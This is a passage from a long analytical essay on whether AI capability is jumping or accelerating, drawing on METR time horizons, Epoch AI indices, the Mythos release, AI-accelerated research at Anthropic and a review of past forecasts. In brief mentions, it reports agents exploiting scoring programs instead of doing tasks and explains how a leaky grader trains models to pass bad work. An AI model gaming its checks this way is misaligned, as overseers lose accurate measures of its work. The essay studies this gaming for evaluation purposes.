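The ingredients therefore came from the literature and a person chose the direction, but the combination was new. According to Williams, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

This contradicts a strict version of the data argument, in which a model can't go beyond what people have written. It is compatible with a looser version, in which a model needs human text as raw material but may combine it in ways that nobody has tried. But human mathematicians also build on what they have read, so the looser version gives no reason to expect ability to stop near human level or to grow slowly.

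A rival attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis gives some support to the claim that models stay near human level. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent months working without AI on a different proof of more than 900 pages. If he can complete it, a person working from the same literature could have solved the problem at about the same time. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

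Before the October release, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026) that the summer's mathematical results were less new than they appeared. That worry is reasonable when an answer may be hidden in an obscure paper, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which thousands of mathematicians had wanted to prove. Still, a new result may not contain a deep new idea. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains the insights mathematicians hoped for.

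Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis removes another suspicion people could have had at first, that models were solving whichever famous problems happened to suit them. His reason is that it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

The proof doesn't show how much of Claude's skill came from trial and error and how much from pretraining. To find out, someone would have to give the base model the same problem and the same help. The base model might have a tiny chance of producing each step, but if it needed more attempts than any computer could run, it would lack the ability in every sense that matters to a user.

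### Work that is hard to check

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of training. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* proposes a "verifier's rule", that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The most suitable tasks are those where everyone agrees on how good an answer is, and where checks take seconds, can run many at a time, and closely track the quality of the work. It also helps if the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A proof in Lean meets most of these criteria, although it can only pass or fail. The essay's example of a poorly suited task is devising a new diet, because a diet that takes a moment to propose can take years to test.

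Slow checks are a problem because training needs so many of them. In one set of experiments by Yue and colleagues, each update used 128 problems with eight attempts at each. A programming model they tested had gone through 832 updates. If the task were to win back unhappy clients and each result took three months to appear, 832 updates would take 208 years, even if all the attempts in each update ran at once.

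An unreliable grader does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts all good work but also 5% of bad work. If a model succeeds in half its attempts, about 5% of its rewards go to bad work. If it succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, about 83% do, and the training mostly teaches it to get bad work past the grader.

Progress has followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

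The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested did badly at two such tasks, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, but models are improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with the newer rating unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because measuring progress poses the same problem as training the models.

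Everyday research inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and puts the length implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark figures are themselves extrapolations, and real work differs from benchmarks in more ways than how easy it is to check. For example, a task may depend on undocumented software or on what a colleague meant. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work than of any single cause.

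### Dependence on tasks and rewards

The counterargument can still hold in a revised form. Ability now depends on the tasks that developers can build and check, as well as on what people have written. Developers build these tasks one field at a time, so agents should improve one field at a time, and fields without good checks should lag. Williams describes a possible outcome in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

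This version fits the evidence of 2026 much better than the original. It also helps explain sudden progress within a field. A company that finds a good way to check some kind of work can generate millions of attempts without waiting for people to write more text. In mathematics, a proof of the most famous problem came only six months after the first solution of a fairly well-known one.

Developers can also prepare materials that make work easier to check. With an answer key, a simple program can mark answers to hard mathematics problems, and a thorough set of tests does the same for software. Experts could write detailed marking guides for legal advice or business plans. Each guide would take effort and cover only one kind of work, so this approach produces a series of separate gains.

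A general jump would require something that spreads across fields. Habits learned on checkable problems, such as testing an idea before relying on it, might do so. The improvement in designing evaluations may be a sign of this, but it could equally come from better pretraining or from training on similar tasks. Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis are still not excellent at judging research, which suggests that such habits do not carry over strongly.

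AI research could provide another route. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Much of that work is easy to test, since a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. But it can take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. If a quarter of researchers' time goes to such judgments and AI speeds up only the rest, research as a whole can go at most four times as fast. That would be a large speedup, but it would reach other fields only through the better models it produced.

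The most direct route to a general jump would be a model that could reliably judge almost any kind of work. Developers already use models to grade chatbots' answers. If such a grader became accurate on business plans, research proposals and legal arguments, developers could soon start training by trial and error in all those fields, because the lack of a good check is a limit they share. Work with delayed results would benefit too, because a good grader could estimate the outcome in advance.

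METR's test of scoring philosophical arguments measures a small part of this skill. A sharp rise in scores on tests like this, across many kinds of work, would be an early sign that the revised counterargument would soon fail.

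## What measurements of agents show: a steady trend, an acceleration or a step

Two sets of measurements cover enough models to show whether agents have already made a sudden jump. METR's time horizons track the length of tasks that agents can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. Both have risen faster since about 2024 than before. Neither shows a jump equal to years of earlier progress, although Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was several months ahead of the trend.

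### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times professionals on its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

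METR first chooses a scaffold for the model, using a small separate set of tasks. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. Staff look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. METR then fits its logistic curve to the corrected results to find the model's horizon.

To find the doubling time, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

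log₂ h = a + t/T

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date, T is the doubling time and a is a constant. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too. That would change a but not T, so the doubling time can be right even if the horizons are wrong.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but this figure still used the old results for the three earliest models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024.

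Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026 that added much longer tasks. They found a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

These figures don't show that growth sped up at each update. By METR's January estimate, models since 2024 were already doubling their horizons every 89 days, which is shorter than 3.6 months (about 110 days). The tasks also changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new tasks it was 131 days, because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

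The acceleration since 2024 also appears in other measures. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of its four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This would mean that a step and an acceleration happened together in late 2024, when developers were also greatly expanding reinforcement learning and the computing power that models use to answer.

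But on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The fourth measure, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, so it may not measure the skills that recent training has improved. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

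The shape of the trend is uncertain in METR's data too. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves fit newer data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Whether any release was a jump

The table gives the discontinuity, in months, for successive record-holders from o3 onwards, comparing each with the model in the row above. It covers only models METR re-estimated in January, plus Claude Opus 4.6, whose figures come from Cotra.

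| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Months ahead of a 196-day trend | Months ahead of a 131-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 1.6 | −0.2 |
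| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.1 | 2.6 |

o3 and Opus 4.6 were each about five months ahead of the long-run trend, but less than three months ahead of the faster trend. The two models that came between them were on the faster trend or slightly behind it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in less than a year, doubling about every 97 days.

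In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked for a jump in the data then available. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring agents to an eight-hour horizon by then. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers did scale it up, and several also trained models using far more computing power than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. He put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He noted that a one-time bump at o3, followed by progress close to the old rate, would also explain the data. The table is consistent with his account for the rest of 2025, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were close to the 196-day trend, but Opus 4.6 departed from that trend.

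The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to show whether the model was a jump. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the model was no better than Opus 4.5 and over two months behind the 131-day trend. At the top, it was 13 months ahead. It could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, so METR had few tasks left that were too hard for it. METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

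If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached 40 hours in about August. In November, Faisal reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks about a working week long. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the two results suggest that fast growth continued without a sudden jump.

### The Mythos step

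The best case for a jump comes from the other measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which draws on many tests and so keeps working when a model has solved nearly all of any one of them. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which includes internal tests and isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

On Anthropic's version, scores had risen by about 15.7 points a year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum essay, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored about 153, and that Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. It took two, so Mythos was about four months ahead of the trend.

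Other ways of fitting the trend give different estimates of the step. When Anthropic fitted a line that could change slope at Opus 4.6, the new slope was 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the old one. Two months at the new rate equals 8.6 months at the old rate, so the step is about six and a half months. But if the trend had already steepened to 28.8 points a year with Opus 4.5, Mythos was only about six weeks ahead of it.

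A step of four to six and a half months is slightly smaller than GPT-4's seven-month lead over the trend on MMLU in 2023, but it is more relevant to general problem-solving because the index covers many tests. The essay also converted the step into a time horizon of 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. That was probably too high, since even in November the best models had a time horizon of about one working week on METR's new tests.

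The step could be a one-off. As Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't sustain. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. Greenblatt's guess at its training compute was roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, but that amount could still have been a large increase for Anthropic. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, and kept the details secret. Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

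The step may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic may train its models with its internal tests in mind, which would raise their scores on its version of the index. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the Mythos score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. But at least one score on Naam's graph doesn't match the public figure, according to the essay, so his conversion may contain errors.

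### Unreleased models and the pace at Anthropic

Later models, including some that Anthropic had not released, make a one-off step less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He thinks that explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included, because scores have kept rising faster than before. Adding these and other recent models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

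A step and an acceleration could both have happened. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong forum user had Claude redraw the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the points quite well. If the change in slope is delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one. The error bars are large enough that the pattern could also be noise.

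When a company holds back models, the public can also see a jump that its developers do not. Suppose a company's models improve by 29 points a year, but it releases none for six months. Its next release would be 14.5 points better than the last, which is about 11 months of progress at the old rate of 15.7 points a year. By the usual calculation, the public would see a discontinuity of five months, even if progress inside the company was smooth.

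The most thorough study of unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and test scores, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

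Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR stated its main conclusions freely and described what was missing, but it also said that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation. The remaining public case relies heavily on AECI, which has wide error bars, so accepting the doubled rate partly requires trusting METR's judgment.

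Even if the estimate is right, the change is an acceleration, not a jump. After a year at double speed, a company's models are a year ahead of the old trend, but they get there gradually.

### How AI research could turn acceleration into a jump

If better agents speed up AI research, that research produces still better agents. Suppose the next year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, takes six months, and each year's worth after that takes half as long as the one before. Ten years' worth would then take just under 12 months, and the last five of those would take about 11 days. Progress would still be continuous, but one release could be years ahead of the previous one. If each year's worth took 90% as long as the one before, ten years' worth would take more than three years, which is too gradual to call a jump.

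Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If the two originally contributed equally, efficiency has to grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

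Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output depends on the square root of each, so a two- to threefold speedup needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy ideas run out sooner at the higher speed, so even more labour is needed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

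Such reports are weak evidence, and people disagree about how to convert them into progress. In an informal poll earlier in 2026, 130 Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times that productivity gain. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If Anthropic's calculation is right, even a twelvefold gain would fall well short of doubling the pace.

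Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, which produces more research, which makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that a fixed supply of computing power would prevent extra labour from helping much, since the pace of progress seems to have doubled without a matching acceleration in compute. But limited compute could begin to matter later, and some improvements may be discoverable only by training larger models, which requires hardware that extra labour can't replace. Davidson concludes that it is still unclear whether progress will compound, but he expects it to become two to three times faster if AI takes over all AI research, even without compounding.

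Money and time could slow the loop as well. According to dprkay, the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Few companies could afford many more such doublings, although the price of a given ability keeps falling. Training on longer tasks also takes longer. One reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that a model's horizon can hardly double every two months through practice on tasks that each take it more than two months to attempt. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

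### Errors in the human times

METR's January set had 31 tasks that were estimated to take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that its writer contributed in an easy and a hard version. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

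Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that was corrected in March. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The January estimates in the table predate it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how far errors in the human completion times could distort the results. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people, and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every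 version of the analysis.

If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. Recent models' true horizons would then be longer than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. This possible error remains untested, but ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check it.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so once models can do the shortest of them, they can soon do most of the others. Agents crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Part of their fast growth in those two years may therefore be an effect of the scale. This can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm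 of the task's length.

### Horizons on real work

Naam objects that METR's tests measure the wrong thing. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons he estimates from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's everyday research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the ratios are 133 and 177.

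The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's figure of 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. On METR's tests it is about a working week, at least ten times as long. The 50% horizon at OpenAI is therefore many times the 80% horizon, while on METR's tests it is usually about four times. So an agent's failures on real work apparently depend less on task length and more on other things, such as missing information or unclear instructions.

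An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible for an agent because it lacks access to some file or system, it must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection himself, as well as the possibilities that the index is a poor basis for estimating horizons and that Anthropic, whose comparable data are not public, is far ahead of its rivals.

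METR agrees with much of his criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It expects horizons on different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels.

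These objections do not much change the estimated growth rate on well-defined software tasks. Even allowing for them, the measurements are unlikely to have missed a jump of several years' progress on such tasks. At a 131-day doubling time, three years of progress would multiply the horizon by more than 300, far more than any of the known errors could hide. But errors in the estimates for two successive models could easily hide a jump of three or four months' progress.

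The companies' records of everyday work are too short to establish a trend, but they show how a large jump could happen. If agents became as good at ordinary research as they are at benchmark tasks, their 80% horizon at OpenAI would grow about 33-fold, or five doublings, even if their benchmark results didn't improve. Naam's data show no sign of this yet. The gap widened between June and October, because the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the one he derived from benchmarks.

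## How forecasts of sudden and of gradual progress have fared

A sudden jump should surprise people who forecast by extending a trend, so past forecasts are further evidence about whether progress comes in jumps. But someone can expect fast progress without a jump, or years of slow progress followed by one. Each forecast therefore needs separate scores for speed (how much AI had improved by the stated date) and shape (whether the improvement was gradual or sudden).

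Several groups have graded forecasts that were tied to specific dates. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence reviewed how far language models had surprised experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the first year with what happened. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), some of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a statistical forecast for the start of 2026.

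The table also includes forecasts by individuals. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and Cybench is a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Speed expected | Shape expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Superforecasters | By June 2022, 13% on MATH (contest problems) and 57% on MMLU | 50% and 68% | Much too slow | None stated |
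| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow | Smooth; the medal settles little |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow, but closer | Sudden; the medal settles little |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Much too slow | None stated |
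| April 2023 | Some early observers of AutoGPT | Several large jumps as people improved the program | Little gain until better models came | No date given | Sudden; not seen |
| Early 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | By January 2026, 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench | 80.9% and 82% | Too fast on one, too slow on the other | Smooth; roughly right |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | Language models probably won't solve mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Too slow | No leap without a new approach; open |
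| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Very fast from 2027; open |
| 2025 | Greenblatt | A real chance of an 8-hour time horizon by August | 2.3 hours, later revised to 3.6 | Too fast | A large jump; not seen |
| January 2026 | Cotra | A 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year | About 40 hours by November | Too slow | Smooth; roughly right |
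| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers, in 2027 | – | Open | Very fast; open |

### Surprise at language models, 2021–23

The largest errors in the table date from 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores a year ahead on two hard tests, MMLU and MATH. They expected the top MMLU score to rise by 13 points, and it rose by 24. They expected the top MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected a lower MATH score than the forecasters did.

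"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that substantial progress would need better methods, so the forecasters had not overlooked an obvious trend. The 50% score came from a version of Google's PaLM that Lewkowycz and colleagues had trained further on technical writing, so it combined a much larger model with specialised training. Of all the results in the table, this one looks most like a jump, but it was limited to one field. Scores on MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, exceeded the forecast by far less.

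In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023. The actual results fell near the middle of his predictions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two results are weak evidence, but if progress had kept jumping, another year of data would not have improved his forecasts so much.

AI Impacts asked researchers about practical milestones in 2016 and again in mid-2022. After the first survey, AI improved more slowly than they had expected at games and robotics, and faster at language. In the second, they expected AI to take years to write a history essay for a high-school class or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The model behind ChatGPT had finished training before the second survey, so the researchers' error was partly about what existing models could do and partly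 about how fast new ones would come.

Surprise also depends on what a person expected beforehand. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the progress had "completely caught me off guard". Even steady improvement would have surprised someone with that expectation.

The 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022. They underestimated AI progress even though the new MATH and MMLU scores were coming out by then. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain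 their low AI forecasts.

Low estimates of spending may be part of the explanation. Both groups thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, which Planned Obsolescence called a massive underestimate. A forecaster who underestimates spending will find progress surprisingly fast even if ability rises smoothly with spending.

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects, had answers by mid-2025. On these questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a rule. On AI, the rule's main weakness is that the MATH benchmark had barely any useful trend to extend.

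### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will take off suddenly. In November 2021 they looked for an event they would give different odds, and chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of this happening between 2022 and 2025 at 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as over 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

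If we start by trusting the two men equally, a gold medal should make us trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he gave it twice the probability (16% against 8%). A failure to win gold would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% against 84%). Both thought gold unlikely, so neither predicted it.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's ability, from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, these figures imply that he thought gold about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if it wasn't. He cautioned that few people had worked on machine proofs, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about fields where many people compete. He also said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

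In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same time the pupils had, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that the result counted. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was by far the hardest, so his second caution applied.

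The medal looks less sudden beside earlier results. Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one harder than any the 2025 models solved. Greg Burnham's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) finds that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 included at least five problems that easy. A professor at UCLA also reported getting gold-medal answers from Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by changing only the scaffolding. The real advance was in reliability, since the winning models had one submission each and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

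The steps were small but came quickly. In March 2025, no model at first did well on the equivalent American contest. Solving one more problem can also turn a silver medal into gold, so a better medal can exaggerate the improvement.

The bet therefore tested the speed of progress, which both men underestimated, but it was a poor test of whether progress would be sudden or gradual. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear disagreement that could be settled before AI had transformed the world. After the result, one reader of the bet recalled that people used to treat slow progress and smooth progress as one view because Christiano seemed to hold both.

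### Forecasts about agents, 2023–25

In April 2023 some people expected programs like AutoGPT to improve in several large steps. They gave no dates or sizes, so their forecast can be judged only on whether progress came in large steps. Running GPT-4 in AutoGPT's loop barely improved its results on GAIA, and useful agents arrived with better models over the next two years. The result closest to a large step came from METR's test of GPT-4, where better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding together nearly doubled the success rate.

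Sarah Constantin, a writer on science and technology, argued at about the same time that AI agents able to threaten humanity would not come in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. She thought they would need a working understanding of cause and effect, and goals that stay the same while their picture of the world changes. Agents that finish a week's work must keep a goal through hundreds of steps, which is some evidence against her belief that these abilities were far off. But her forecast for the 2020s has three years left to run, and researchers have no agreed test for either ability.

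*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, from October 2023, called AutoGPT "pretty bad" but saw a lot of room for improvement. Its author thought it possible that by the end of 2024 agents would be running social-media accounts or selling consulting services, with a lot of human help. The forecast was about right on speed, since agents that people would pay for began to appear in the second half of 2024. Unlike most forecasters, the author also said beforehand that if agents hadn't improved by then, it would be slight evidence for slower progress.

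Many people in the industry said that 2025 would be "the year of agents", and for programmers it was. Claude Code's usage grew more than tenfold in three months, and by September it was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. OpenAI struggled to find users for ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July and promoted for tasks such as booking a trip. Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted this difference in April, in a scenario where personal assistants fail to catch on in mid-2025 while coding and research agents begin to change those professions.

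Lifland and Kokotajlo's numerical forecasts were less accurate. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Across all their measures, they estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% after more data came in by July 2026. Time horizons grew almost exactly as the central path of their model predicted, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

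Pimpale and colleagues assumed that progress would be smooth. They fitted a straight line to the ratings that users gave models in blind comparisons, plotted by release date. They then extended the line and used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into test scores. On past data, this method typically missed by about 9.5 percentage points. Its forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. They also predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified for models in a simple scaffold, but the public record scores contain no fair comparison. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, they predicted 0.73 and the best score was 1.13. They had warned that the method did not account for gains from longer reasoning.

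Most of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI graded were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were still close to the actual results.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
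| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

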